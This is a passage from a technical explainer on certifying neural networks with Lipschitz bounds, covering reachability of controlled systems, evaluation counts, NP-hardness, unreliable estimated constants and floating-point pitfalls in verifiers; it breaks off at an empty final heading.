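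The quadrotor drone has six state variables, three for position and three for velocity. Its controller has two hidden layers of 32 neurons. Entesari and colleagues followed the drone for 12 steps, or 1.2 seconds of flight. The starting box is 0.02, 0.1 and 0.05 wide in the three position variables but only 0.0002 wide in each velocity variable, so at the first step the search mainly has to cut the position inputs.

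They report no running time for the quadrotor, but later work shows how quickly such searches grow. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) reports the same kind of box search on a quadrotor for ten steps with ε = 0.01. Even with bounds that also use the gradient at each centre, it needed 908,000 branches and 320 seconds. Ten steps in six dimensions require 120 searches, so each search needed about 7,600 branches on average, compared with about 215 for the double integrator at the same tolerance. Adding curvature to the bounds reduced the quadrotor's total to 120,000 branches and 109 seconds.

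### How errors accumulate over time

Each step starts from the enclosure that the previous step produced, including its excess. Suppose the combined map has an l∞ constant of L, and each search adds at most ε to the side of a box. An excess of e at one step can become Le at the next, plus a new ε. After T steps the excess is at most

ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(T−1)).

If L = 1/2, the excess stays below 2ε. If L = 2, it can reach 4,095ε after 12 steps, which is about 4 for a tolerance of ε = 0.001.

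This formula compares the computed boxes with the boxes that exact searches would give, and even those can be much too large. Suppose a system rotates its state by 45° at each step, and the starting set is a square with sides parallel to the axes. After one step the true set is the same square standing on a corner, and the smallest upright box around it is √2 times as wide. The next step rotates this larger box and encloses the result in another upright box. After eight steps the true set is back where it began, but the computed box is 16 times as wide. This growth is called the wrapping effect. Boxes that rotate with the set avoid it in this example, but they can't exactly match a set that becomes curved.

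We can also avoid repeated wrapping by computing each enclosure directly from the initial states. In *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems*, Zhang, Ruan and Xu (2023) treat the state at time t as a function of the initial state and run a separate nested search on it for each time of interest. Their tool, DeepNNC, never feeds one enclosure into the next, so no excess carries over.

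The price is a larger constant. Let Lₓ and Lᵤ limit how fast the machine's rate of change responds to its state and to the control, and let Lₙ be the controller's constant. Zhang and colleagues show that over one control period of length δ, the distance between two trajectories grows by a factor of at most

(1 + LᵤLₙδ) · exp(Lₓδ).

For k periods, we raise this factor to the power k. If all three constants are 1 and δ = 0.1, the resulting constant is about 7 after ten periods and about 17,400 after fifty. The true constant may be far smaller if the controller keeps the machine stable. DeepNNC's search estimates the constant from evaluations instead of using this formula, so its enclosures lack the proof that a certificate requires.

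On six small benchmarks, DeepNNC took between 0.4 and 3.7 seconds, and Zhang and colleagues report that it was 37 to 768 times faster on average than three other tools. In their comparison, most of its enclosures had about twice the area covered by 1,000 simulated states, and one had 26 times that area, though they describe the enclosures as slightly larger.

Zhang and colleagues then analysed an airplane model with 12 state variables, six of which could vary at the start. The benchmark lets these six range from 0 to 1, but they searched only from 0.9 to 1, a millionth of the volume. They found that some variables end up entirely outside the required range. Such a small part of the starting region is enough to show that a system is unsafe, but a proof of safety would have to cover all of it.

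Newer tools keep more information from one step to the next without relying on a single constant. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) introduces CLIPPER, which can bound later states by linear functions of the initial state. This preserves connections that separate boxes discard. CLIPPER solved 10 of 12 benchmark problems, more than any of the five other tools tested. It still reports its results as upright boxes, and Akinwande and colleagues suspect that wrapping is why another tool, CORA, outperformed it on systems that turn. On one model of a steered vehicle, CORA took 13 seconds and CLIPPER took 79. No tool solved the quadrotor problem with 12 state variables or a spacecraft docking problem with four.

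### Choosing between the two designs

Ruan et al. and Entesari et al. tested their tools on different networks, so we can't tell from their running times which design is faster. We can get some indication from how the procedures work.

Branch and bound is usually the better choice when three or more inputs vary. It keeps one list of boxes for the whole region, so a low value found in one box can eliminate boxes elsewhere. In a strict nested search, every inner search has to reach its tolerance, even where the values are clearly too high to matter. Branch and bound also gives a valid lower bound for the whole region after a single evaluation, while a nested search has no such bound until its first inner searches have finished. Finally, branch and bound lets us use a smaller regional constant, or a different kind of bound, on any box.

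Nested search suits problems with one or two inputs, and problems where some inputs affect the output much less than others. Each level can use a separate Lipschitz constant for its input, so an input with almost no effect needs only one or two evaluations per search. The standard box search cuts a box's longest side even when that input hardly changes the output. We can reduce this waste by first rescaling each input in proportion to its constant. Nested search also needs little memory because it stores only one sawtooth per level, while box search can end up storing hundreds of thousands of boxes.

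Both designs work best when few inputs vary, as in many control problems. For networks with many inputs, Entesari and colleagues note that splitting on whether individual ReLU neurons are active can be more efficient.

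## How many evaluations a guarantee needs

Before running a search, we can estimate the number of evaluations N it will need. The estimate depends on the number of inputs n, the Lipschitz constant K, the tolerance ε and how much of the box has values close to the minimum. In this section, K is an l∞ constant.

### The grid count

The simplest way to guarantee a tolerance is to evaluate w on an even grid. We divide the unit box, where every input ranges from 0 to 1, into cubes of side s and evaluate w at the centre of each. No point of a cube is further than s/2 from the centre, so w can fall at most Ks/2 below the value there. Setting s = 2ε/K keeps this within ε, and the grid then needs

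N = (K/(2ε))ⁿ

evaluations, with K/(2ε) rounded up to a whole number. For K = 10 and ε = 0.05, that is 100 evaluations for one input, 10⁴ for two and 10¹⁶ for eight. At a million evaluations per second, the search over eight inputs would take about 317 years.

If each input ranges over an interval of length a, we replace K with aK. If eight pixels can each move by up to 0.1 in either direction, then a = 0.2 and we need 20⁸ evaluations, which would take about seven hours at the same speed.

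By this formula, a billion evaluations are enough for up to four inputs if K/(2ε) is 100, nine if it is 10, and 29 if it is 2. If K/(2ε) is at most 1, one evaluation at the centre is enough for any number of inputs.

On a constant function, no method that uses only K and the evaluated values can do better than this grid. Every evaluation returns the same value v, so at a point whose nearest evaluation is a distance r away, we can only prove that w ≥ v − Kr. Proving that w ≥ v − ε throughout the box therefore requires every point to lie within ε/K of an evaluation. Each evaluation covers a cube of side 2ε/K, so covering the unit box takes at least (K/(2ε))ⁿ evaluations.

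### The integral that predicts the cost

Most functions need fewer evaluations, because a value well above the minimum rules out a larger cube. If w(c) is Δ above the minimum, evaluating it proves that w ≥ min w − ε throughout a cube of side 2(Δ + ε)/K around c. Adding up the cubes needed in each part of the box gives the estimate

N ≈ (K/2)ⁿ × ∫ dx / (w(x) − min w + ε)ⁿ.

Bachoc and colleagues studied algorithms whose error bounds must be valid for every function with Lipschitz constant K. They proved that the fewest evaluations such an algorithm can need is proportional to this integral, up to a logarithm of 1/ε and factors that depend on n, K and the best constant. With one input, the integral is the same as in the bound by Hansen, Jaumard and Lu, who wrote in 1991 that extending their results to several inputs appeared difficult.

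The factor (K/2)ⁿ comes from counting cubes and is only approximate. The proven factors are too far apart to help plan how many evaluations to run, since the one in the upper bound is about (2,000K)ⁿ on the unit box. For the three-neuron network with ε = 0.1, the cube estimate is about 4, 11 and 19 evaluations for K = 1, 3 and 5.20, and the actual searches took 3, 17 and 29.

The next table gives the estimate for functions on the unit box with K = 10 and ε = 0.05. In the valleys, w is the slope times the l∞ distance from the centre of the box.

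| Function | 1 input | 2 inputs | 8 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 100 | 10,000 | 10¹⁶ |
| Valley with slope 1 | 24 | 300 | 290 million |
| Valley with slope 5 | 8 | 24 | 3,000 |

A search that repeatedly halves boxes can need more evaluations, because it cannot produce cubes of exactly the right size. This can nearly double the number of cubes along each side, which multiplies the total by up to 2ⁿ.

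How fast N grows as the tolerance ε shrinks also depends on the function's shape. On a constant function, N grows like 1/εⁿ. For a smooth, bowl-shaped minimum, it can grow like 1/ε^(n/2), according to *Certified Multi-Fidelity Zeroth-order Optimization* (de Montbrun and Gerchinovitz, 2023). For a valley with straight sides, it grows only like the logarithm of 1/ε. For the double integrator, which has two inputs, making the tolerance 100 times smaller increased the number of branches eightfold, but would have increased the grid count 10,000-fold.

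We can estimate the integral in advance by running a gradient search, using the lowest value it finds in place of min w, and averaging 1/(w(x) − min w + ε)ⁿ over random inputs. The estimate is usually too low when w has many input variables, because the points near the minimum contribute most to the integral and random sampling rarely hits them.

If we only need to prove that w > t, we can stop working on a cube as soon as its lower bound exceeds t. We then replace min w − ε with t in the integral. For a constant function 0.5 above the threshold, with eight inputs and K = 10, this proof takes 10⁸ evaluations, while estimating the minimum to within 0.05 takes 10¹⁶.

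### The eight-pixel searches that finished

DeepGO completed its searches over eight pixels with ε = 0.05, so they cannot have been strict searches of nearly flat functions with K = 10. For the handwritten 0, the confidence varied by 25.6 percentage points. Any two points of the unit box are at most 1 apart in l∞, so a valid K must be at least 0.256. A grid needs 3⁸ = 6,561 evaluations with K = 0.256 and 100 million with K = 1.

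The shape of the function may also have reduced the number of evaluations. If the confidence was about 0.25 above its minimum in most of the box, each evaluation there ruled out a cube six times as wide as an evaluation at the minimum would. That reduces the count by a factor of up to 6⁸, or about 1.7 million. The maximum needed almost no search, because a confidence can't exceed 100% and a value of 99.98% is already within the tolerance.

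The searches may also have finished because DeepGO's estimate of K was too small. Ruan and colleagues don't report the values of K it used, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

### The price of a loose constant

The estimate is proportional to Kⁿ, so doubling K multiplies the number of evaluations by 2ⁿ, or 256 for eight inputs. The l2 product bound for the three-neuron network was 5.20 times the best constant. A bound that loose on a function of eight inputs would multiply the number of evaluations by about 530,000, and tightening it to 3 times the best constant would divide the number by 81. Spending several minutes on a semidefinite program to tighten the bound can therefore save much more time in the search.

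Bachoc and colleagues' lower bound also depends on the gap between K and the best constant K₀. On the unit box, their constants imply that every certified algorithm needs more than

((K − K₀)/256)ⁿ / (4(1 + m)) × ∫ dx / (w(x) − min w + ε)ⁿ

evaluations, where m is log₂(K/ε) rounded up. This holds even for an algorithm designed for one particular w, because its certificate must also be valid for every other function that has Lipschitz constant K and the same evaluated values.

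If there are too few evaluations, some region around a near-optimal point contains none of them. The proof adds a narrow spike to the function in that region, pointing up or down, with slope K − K₀. The new function still has Lipschitz constant K and matches the original at every evaluated point, so the algorithm returns the same answer for both. If the spike points the right way, that answer is wrong by more than ε for the new function.

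If K = K₀, no slope is left for the spike, so the lower bound becomes zero and two evaluations can be enough. Take w(x) = −K‖x‖ on the unit ball with at least two inputs, which is highest at the centre and lowest on the whole boundary. An evaluation at the centre proves that w ≥ −K everywhere, and a second one on the boundary gives the value −K. This is the exact minimum, although the integral grows at least as fast as 1/ε^(n−1). If we use a slightly larger constant K′, the first evaluation leaves a gap of K′ − K, and for any ε smaller than this gap the search has to check the whole boundary. With one input, Bachoc and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same form even for K = K₀, so there is no such exception.

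They consider it unrealistic to know the best constant of an unknown function exactly, but for a small ReLU network, LipMIP and ExLipBaB can compute it from the weights. The weights can also give smaller constants for parts of the box, which the lower bound does not take into account. For example, in a region where every ReLU neuron is inactive, the constant is 0 and one evaluation is enough.

### The time between evaluations

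Choosing where to evaluate next also takes time. With several inputs, the sawtooth method does this by finding the lowest point of a surface made of N cones. Bouttier and colleagues compare this task to computing a Voronoi diagram, which divides space into regions by which of N points is nearest and takes time exponential in the number of dimensions. Bachoc and colleagues expect the total time to grow like N raised to a power proportional to n.

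They avoid this problem with certified DOO, a version of the deterministic optimistic optimisation algorithm that also returns an error bound. It works like the box search in the previous section, except that on the unit box it halves every side at once, so each split creates 2ⁿ smaller boxes, each of which needs an evaluation. It stores the bounds in a heap, a data structure that finds the lowest of N entries in about log N steps. A search with N evaluations therefore takes about N log N steps, plus the time for the evaluations. For a million evaluations, that is roughly 20 million steps, which is usually little compared with a million passes through a network.

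The memory needed grows in proportion to N. Storing the centres of a billion eight-dimensional boxes in double precision takes 64 gigabytes, so a computation can run out of memory before it runs out of time.

Bouttier and colleagues conjecture that simpler methods such as DOO need more evaluations than the sawtooth method by a sizeable constant factor. Part of this excess is easy to remove. Certified DOO subtracts K times the full side of a cube from the value at its centre, although no point of the cube is more than half a side from the centre. Using half the side still gives a valid bound and reduces the number of evaluations by a factor of up to about 2ⁿ on flat functions.

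De Montbrun and Gerchinovitz extended the method to evaluations that take more computation the more accurate they are. The bound for a large box is already loose, so an approximate value is nearly as useful as an exact one. Their algorithm evaluates the function to within K times the box's size and subtracts the possible error from the bound. For a neural network, we could run the first evaluations in low-precision arithmetic if we can prove a limit on the rounding error.

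### Whether the size of the network matters

Ruan and colleagues claim that the complexity of their method depends on the number of inputs that vary, not on the number of neurons. But the network's size still affects the time per evaluation and can have an enormous effect on K.

The best constant itself can grow exponentially with depth. The function

T(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1/2)

rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of [0, 1] and falls back to 0 on the second half. If we feed its output into another copy, we double both the slope and the number of peaks. A chain of 30 copies has only 60 neurons, but its best constant is 2³⁰, or about a billion. For any tolerance below 1, Piyavskii's algorithm needs 2³⁰ + 1 evaluations to prove that the minimum is 0, even though there is only one input.

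Methods that read the weights can't avoid this growth in general. Froese, Grillo and colleagues proved in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) that deciding whether a ReLU network ever gives a positive output is NP-hard even with one input, if the number of layers is unlimited. In their construction, the input is a number with many digits. The first layers extract the digits one at a time, and the later layers check whether those digits encode a solution to a logic puzzle.

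If the number of layers is fixed, we can find the exact minimum by listing all the regions where the network is linear and solving a linear program on each. With n inputs and ℓ − 1 hidden layers of m neurons each, this takes about m^((ℓ−1)n) steps, times a polynomial in the size of the problem. For eight inputs and one hidden layer of 100 neurons, the first factor is again 10¹⁶.

Froese and colleagues prove that, under the exponential time hypothesis, this exponent is essentially the best possible, and that it must grow in proportion to the number of inputs even with one hidden layer. Their proof starts from the problem of finding k mutually connected points in a graph, one of each of k colours. They build a network with k inputs whose maximum is k + k(k − 1)/2 if such a group exists and at least 1 lower if not. With eight inputs, the maximum is 36 if the group exists and at most 35 otherwise.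 The amount of computation therefore depends on the number of neurons, and this dependence becomes steeper as more inputs vary.

### What NP-completeness says about reachability

The reachability problem is to decide whether some input in a region produces an output that meets a given condition, such as w ≤ t. A problem is NP-complete if its solutions are quick to check and it is at least as hard as every other problem whose solutions are quick to check.

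Ruan and colleagues show that reachability is hard by translating logic formulas into networks. A formula consists of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. Each variable becomes an input, positive for true and negative for false. The example clause becomes ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) + ReLU(−c), which is positive exactly when at least one part of the clause is true. The objective w is minus the smallest of these sums.

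If some choice satisfies the formula, setting the inputs to 1 and −1 accordingly gives w ≤ −1. If none does, at least one sum is always 0, so w is 0 everywhere. The formula is therefore satisfiable if and only if w goes below 0 somewhere. Ruan and colleagues state this incorrectly as "satisfiable if and only if w cannot reach 0", but w is always 0 when all the inputs are 0.

This construction also shows that the problem can be hard even when K is small and the tolerance is large. Each sum has three terms, so w has an l∞ constant of at most 3, but any certificate with a tolerance below 1 would determine whether the formula is satisfiable.

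Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, point out flaws in this proof and in the earlier Reluplex proof. They give a corrected proof that reachability is NP-complete for networks with piecewise linear activations. To show that a solution is quick to check, they record which linear piece each neuron uses, which leaves a linear program solvable in polynomial time. They also prove that the problem stays NP-hard with one hidden layer and one output.

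NP-completeness means that an unsafe input is quick to check once we have it. It does not imply that the search for one is fast, and it does not make DeepGO's complexity lower than that of its competitors, contrary to what Ruan and colleagues suggest. A proof of safety has to show that no unsafe input exists, and NP-completeness does not guarantee that there is a short proof of this.

Sälzer and Lange's argument gives a polynomial-time method for verifying networks with a bounded number of nonlinear neurons, so not every network is hard to verify. For example, a network with 20 ReLU neurons requires solving at most 2²⁰, or about a million, linear programs, however many inputs vary.

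## Guessed constants, rounding and other ways the guarantee fails

On [1, 3], the three-neuron network outputs 1 at both ends and has its minimum of 0 at x = 2. A search that evaluates both ends and estimates K from the observed slope gets K = 0. The tooth between the two points then has height 1, which equals the lowest value found, so the gap is zero and the search stops with a reported minimum of 1. With the valid constant K = 1, the same two evaluations give a tooth of height 0 at x = 2, and one more evaluation there confirms that the minimum is 0. Both searches end with a gap of zero, so the gap alone doesn't show which answer is right.

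### Estimating K during the search

DeepGO sets K by a rule of this kind. As the search proceeds, Ruan and colleagues take the steepest slope between neighbouring evaluated points and multiply it by a factor η > 1:

K = η × max over j of |w(yⱼ) − w(yⱼ₋₁)| / |yⱼ − yⱼ₋₁|.

The factor is meant as a safety margin, but it does nothing when the observed slope is 0 and little when it is small. Suppose the search applies the rule after evaluating the two ends of an interval, where the values differ by Δ. The tooth is then ηΔ/2 below the average of the two values, and the lower value is Δ/2 below it, so the gap is

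(η − 1)Δ/2.

If this is at most ε, the search stops at once, regardless of the network's outputs between the two ends. A class confidence lies between 0 and 1, so Δ is at most 1. With the tolerance of 0.05 from DeepGO's experiments, any η up to 1.1 would end every one-input search after two evaluations. With η = 2, the search would stop whenever the outputs at the two ends differ by 0.1 or less.

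Ruan and colleagues argue that the rule does not affect convergence, because the estimate tends to η times the steepest slope, which is more than the best constant. Even if this were true, it would prove nothing about a search that stops after finitely many evaluations. It also assumes that the evaluated points eventually fill the interval, and they usually don't. Take

w(x) = ReLU(x) − 20 ReLU(x − 0.5) + 40 ReLU(x − 0.6) − 20 ReLU(x − 0.7), for x in [0, 1].

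This function equals x except for a dip between 0.5 and 0.7, where it falls to −1.4. Its best Lipschitz constant is 21, but with η = 1.5, the values at 0 and 1 give K = 1.5. The search evaluates x = 1/6 and later x ≈ 0.31, and finds slopes of exactly 1 each time. The tooth between 0.31 and 1 then has height 0.13, which is above the value found at x = 0, so the search never returns to that part of the interval and misses the dip. The search's lower bound approaches 0 as the tolerance shrinks.

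DeepAgn uses the same rule for networks whose weights are hidden. It needs only the confidence values that a network returns, so it can analyse feedforward networks, recurrent networks (which process a sequence one element at a time) and mixtures of the two. Zhang and colleagues prove that a recurrent network is Lipschitz continuous on inputs of fixed length by unrolling its loop into an ordinary chain of layers. The proof shows that a finite K exists, but the search needs a number at least as large as the smallest valid constant, and the network's outputs alone don't provide one. The "provable guarantees" in their paper therefore depend on an estimate that may be too low.

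There are practical reasons to estimate K. An accurate estimate can make the search much faster than a loose proved bound, especially with many inputs. Sometimes the weights are unavailable, for example when a company only offers access to its model over the internet. An estimate can also guide a search for unsafe inputs, and any input it finds can be checked quickly, regardless of the K used.

A proof that no unsafe input exists, by contrast, depends on K at every point the search skipped. If the weights are available, we can use the estimated K to choose where to evaluate, then recompute the final bound from the same evaluations with a proved K, which gives a valid though possibly loose bound. In the example on [1, 3], recomputing replaces the false minimum of 1 with a valid lower bound of 0 without any further evaluation.

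### Optimisers built for an unknown constant

Many papers on global optimisation deal with functions whose Lipschitz constant is unknown. Their methods aim to find a good value with few evaluations. Most describe the search for a maximum.

DIRECT, which Jones and colleagues published in 1993, works without choosing a value of K. It divides the region into boxes and, in each round, splits those that would have the most promising bound for some possible value of K. Small values of K favour boxes with good values at their centres, and large ones favour big boxes, so the method eventually explores everywhere. *Derivative-Free Global Optimization Algorithms* (2019) notes that its convergence depends on an assumption of local smoothness. After any finite number of rounds, each K gives a different bound on the optimum, and DIRECT cannot determine which values of K are valid.

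Malherbe and Vayatis (2017), in *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions*, introduced LIPO for a known K and an adaptive version, AdaLIPO, for an unknown one. LIPO draws random points and evaluates a point x only if

min over i of (w(xᵢ) + K‖x − xᵢ‖) ≥ the highest value found so far.

The left side is the upper bound that all the cones together give at x, so a point that fails the test cannot be better than the best one found. AdaLIPO applies the same test with an estimated K, and spends some of its evaluations on uniformly random points to improve the estimate. Malherbe and Vayatis prove that the best value found converges to the true maximum. For LIPO and AdaLIPO with n inputs, *LIPO+* (2024) gives a convergence rate of at least t^(−1/n) after t evaluations, with high probability. With eight inputs, halving the error at that rate takes 256 times as many evaluations.

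ECP, short for *Every Call is Precious*, replaces the estimate with a trial constant that keeps growing. Fourati, Kharrat and colleagues (2025), in *Every Call is Precious*, start from a small value and multiply it by a fixed factor after each evaluation, and also whenever too many random points fail the test. Once the trial constant reaches the true K, the test no longer rejects any point that could be the maximum. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error after N evaluations is at most

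D · i^(1/n) · K · (ln(1/δ)/N)^(1/n),

where D is the diameter of the region and i is the number of evaluations after which the trial constant reaches K. Both K and i are unknown, so the user cannot compute this bound. If the trial constant starts at 0.01 and grows by 10% per evaluation, it can take about 73 evaluations to reach K = 10 and 121 to reach K = 1,000. During the search, we can't tell whether it has got there.

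In practice ECP finds good values. Fourati and colleagues compared it with ten other methods on 30 problems, allowing 50 evaluations per run and averaging over 100 runs. ECP found the highest average value, or tied for it, on 13 problems, and the next best method did so on 10. None of the methods had to prove that no better value existed.

None of these methods can produce a certificate from samples alone, because without an upper bound on K, the function could spike to any height between samples. Bachoc and colleagues assume K is known and suggest that certified algorithms cannot adapt to a function's unknown smoothness.

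Random sampling also gives no probabilistic guarantee without K. With eight inputs, a spike of depth 1 and l∞ slope 10 occupies a cube of side 0.2, which is 2.56 millionths of the unit box's volume. A million uniformly random points have about an 8% chance of all missing it. If the slope can be 100, the cube's volume can be a hundred million times smaller, and the same million points would almost certainly miss the spike.

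### CLEVER and sampled gradients

CLEVER, a robustness score that Weng and colleagues published in 2018, estimates a regional Lipschitz constant from gradients. It samples batches of random points around an input and records the largest gradient norm in each batch. It then fits an extreme value distribution, a type used to model maxima, to these norms and takes the upper end of the distribution as the constant. Dividing the classifier's margin by this number gives a distance within which the prediction supposedly cannot change.

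A guarantee needs a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. An attack gives only an upper bound, because a better attack might succeed with a smaller change. CLEVER was meant to supply the lower bound, but Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objects that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". Under gradient masking, the gradients near an input reveal little about how the output changes over larger distances. Goodfellow shows that CLEVER then overestimates the change needed to fool the network, as a weak attack does.

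A network that first rounds each pixel to one of a few brightness levels has slope 0 except at its jumps, like a hard threshold. A Lipschitz constant estimated from sampled gradients is therefore 0, which makes the supposedly safe distance infinite.

*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies that the method uses the scores before the final softmax or sigmoid, so it avoids the flat parts of those functions. It also argues that a large random sample is likely to escape a small region of masked gradients, but accepts that layers with no usable gradient, such as rounding, remain a concern. Using the earlier scores does remove one common cause of small gradients. A large sample doesn't help if the steep region is small, as in the calculation with a million random points above.

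Better sampling cannot remove this limitation. Nazarov, Gehret and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity*, divide the input region into parts and take more samples where the gradients have been large or variable. Within a minute, their method handled networks with 704 hidden neurons, while LipMIP reached 192. They prove that the estimate converges to the best constant but is always a lower bound. They say that it improves on LipSDP, whose upper bound was at least 356% higher on one network. The estimate may well be closer to the best constant, but a certificate requires an upper bound. Sampling can still disprove a claimed K, since a single true gradient with a norm above K is enough.

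### Constants that come out too low

A valid method can still return an invalid K if the software rounds in the wrong direction. In *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks*, Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues (2022) avoid this with lipDT, a tool that uses interval arithmetic. It replaces every number with an interval that contains it and, after each operation, rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, so the final interval contains the exact answer.

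They tested other tools on a network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons and two outputs, and bounded the l∞ constant of the first output. The input box had a radius of 10⁻⁷ and was centred where both neurons switch, so it contains four linear pieces. We can compute each gradient from the weights that they print:

| Active neurons | Gradient | l1 norm | Tools that returned this value |
|---|---|---|---|
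| Neither | (0, 0) | 0 | none |
| First only | (0.207, −0.116) | 0.3227 | lipDT |
| Second only | (−0.194, 0.087) | 0.2816 | CLEVER |
| Both | (0.013, −0.029) | 0.0411 | LipMIP, Fast-Lip, ZLip |

The correct constant is 0.3227. CLEVER's value is 13% too low. The other three tools use methods that are valid in exact arithmetic, but the value they return is 87% too low. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to floating-point errors. The centre of the box is near (−4.8, −7.4), where neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ apart. The box is only 2 × 10⁻⁷ wide, so a program using that format may store both ends of a side as the same number and detect only one of the four pieces.

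SeqLip returned 0.2130 in the same test. That value is the l2 length of the gradient with only the second neuron active, so at least part of the apparent error comes from comparing an l2 constant with an l∞ one.

The errors are much smaller in ordinary cases. As the box grew, the estimates from CLEVER, LipMIP, Fast-Lip and ZLip came to match the correct value. On a digit classifier with 784 inputs and a box of radius 0.001, LipMIP's result was too low by about 8 parts in 100 million, which rounding up the seventh decimal place would fix. But lipDT can't search such a box thoroughly, because each split halves every side and would create 2⁷⁸⁴ smaller boxes. Zhou and colleagues expect it to handle up to about ten inputs when it needs to split, though its running time grows almost linearly with the network's depth and width.

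### Solver tolerances in LipSDP

LipSDP proves that K is valid by finding multipliers for which a certain matrix has no negative eigenvalue. Numerical solvers usually stop when this condition holds to within a small tolerance, so the matrix may still have a slightly negative eigenvalue. Suppose a solver returns K² = 8.999, or K of about 2.9998, for the three-neuron network, with the multipliers 3, 6 and 6. The lowest eigenvalue is then about −0.00033. Exchanging the network's last two biases gives a network with the same weight matrices but a best constant of 3, so the returned K is too small for that network.

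For a network with one hidden layer and activation slopes between 0 and 1, the repair is simple. If no eigenvalue is below −δ, the inequality in the proof can fail by at most δ(‖d‖² + ‖z‖²), where d is the change in the input and z the change in the neurons' outputs. The activations never enlarge a change, so ‖z‖ ≤ ‖W₁‖ ‖d‖, and

K′ = √(K² + δ(1 + ‖W₁‖²))

is valid as long as the multipliers are not negative. In the example ‖W₁‖² = 3, and K′² is about 9.0003. The bound on the lowest eigenvalue must itself be rigorous, so we need interval arithmetic or exact fractions to compute it.

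### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

Programming mistakes can also invalidate a certificate. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) examined the certification software that Leino and colleagues published in 2021 with their training method for robust networks. They found three ways to make the software certify outputs that were not robust.

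The first involves power iteration, which already approaches a matrix norm from below. To avoid dividing by zero, the software added 10⁻⁹ to each vector's length before rescaling it. When the weights were very small, this addition was larger than the length and made the estimated norm shrink. Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary digit classifier, then repeatedly halved the weights in one layer and doubled those in the next, which has almost no effect on the true constant. The software reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were correctly classified and robust to changes of l2 size 1.58. The researchers found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 of the images reported as robust.

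The second mistake was in how the software compared scores. It was supposed to exclude only the winning class from the list of rivals, but it excluded every class with the same score as the winner. If all the scores were equal, no rivals remained, and the software certified the output at any distance. Such an input lies exactly on the boundary between classes, so it is the least robust possible. Tobler and colleagues found such inputs by gradient descent.

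The third problem was floating-point underflow, where a result too small for the number format becomes 0. With weights near 10⁻³⁸, the computed constant was 0, so every output appeared robust at every distance.

Tobler and colleagues then wrote their own certifier in Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs about the code. It computes a constant for the difference between each pair of class scores, and certifies an output if the highest score exceeds every other score by more than the matching constant times the allowed distance. It uses Gram iteration, which approaches each norm from above, and calculates with exact fractions. To keep the fractions from growing too long, it cuts numbers off after 16 decimal places and adds a bound on the resulting error. It computes square roots with an ancient method whose estimates never fall below the true root.

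| Data | Hidden neurons | l2 distance | Time to compute constants | Certified outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,024 | 0.3 | 17 min | 95.74% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 1,664 | 0.25 | 20 min | 83.65% |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photos) | 1,536 | 0.141 | 19 h | 46.12% |

Once the constants are ready, certifying each output takes about 8 milliseconds. The certified percentages are within 0.3 points of those from the unverified software, so the verified arithmetic lost almost no accuracy on these normally trained networks. On the digits, attacks showed that at most 97.46% of the outputs were robust, so the certified share is close to the best possible. The mistakes matter most when the person who supplies the network or its inputs wants to deceive the user.

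The Dafny proof takes a few standard facts about matrix norms as axioms, and it covers only fully connected ReLU networks without biases. It also treats the network as computing with exact real numbers, while networks in practice use floating-point arithmetic.

### The deployed network is a different function

In floating-point arithmetic, the order of additions can change the result. A 32-bit number holds about seven significant decimal digits, so 1 + 2²⁴ rounds to 2²⁴. The sum (1 + 2²⁴) − 2²⁴ therefore gives 0, while 1 + (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) gives 1. With 64-bit numbers, both give 1. A malicious designer could build a neuron around such a sum to make the network's answer change on only one kind of computer.

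Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, created networks that detect the order and precision of the arithmetic and behave differently in deployment. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. Many verifiers correctly bound the output in exact arithmetic, but Szász and colleagues prove that these bounds don't necessarily hold for the output the deployed network actually computes, even for interval methods. They argue that bounding the deployed network's output takes far more computation.

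Rounding also breaks the Lipschitz inequality at very short distances. The activation SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), always rises in exact arithmetic, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that the 32-bit version can fall. It returns 0.9375 at x = 15 and about 0.93749994 at x ≈ 15.000003. The slope between these points is about 0.021 in size, while the true slope at 15 is 0.004. A test for violations of K therefore has to allow for rounding when two inputs are very close.

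We can include rounding in the search if we have a bound on it. Suppose the computed value ŵ(x) is never more than e away from the exact value w(x) anywhere in the box. Then for every representable input x within distance r of an evaluated point c,

ŵ(x) ≥ ŵ(c) − K r − 2e.

One e covers the error at c and the other the error at x. This is the search with lowered cones that Vanderbei used for functions with no Lipschitz constant. The search still stops if the tolerance is larger than 2e.

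Standard error analysis provides such a bound. For a sum of n products wᵢxᵢ in 32-bit arithmetic, the error is at most about n · 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of the |wᵢxᵢ|, in whatever order the computer adds them, provided that no number overflows or underflows. With 784 inputs and absolute products adding up to 100, this is about 0.005. The later layers can multiply each layer's error by at most their Lipschitz constant, and adding up these contributions gives e, which can be a very loose bound for deep networks. For the sum with 2²⁴, the formula gives an error bound of about 6, which is large enough to reveal that trick. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) is about this combination of Lipschitz certificates and rounding.

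### Verifying the program itself

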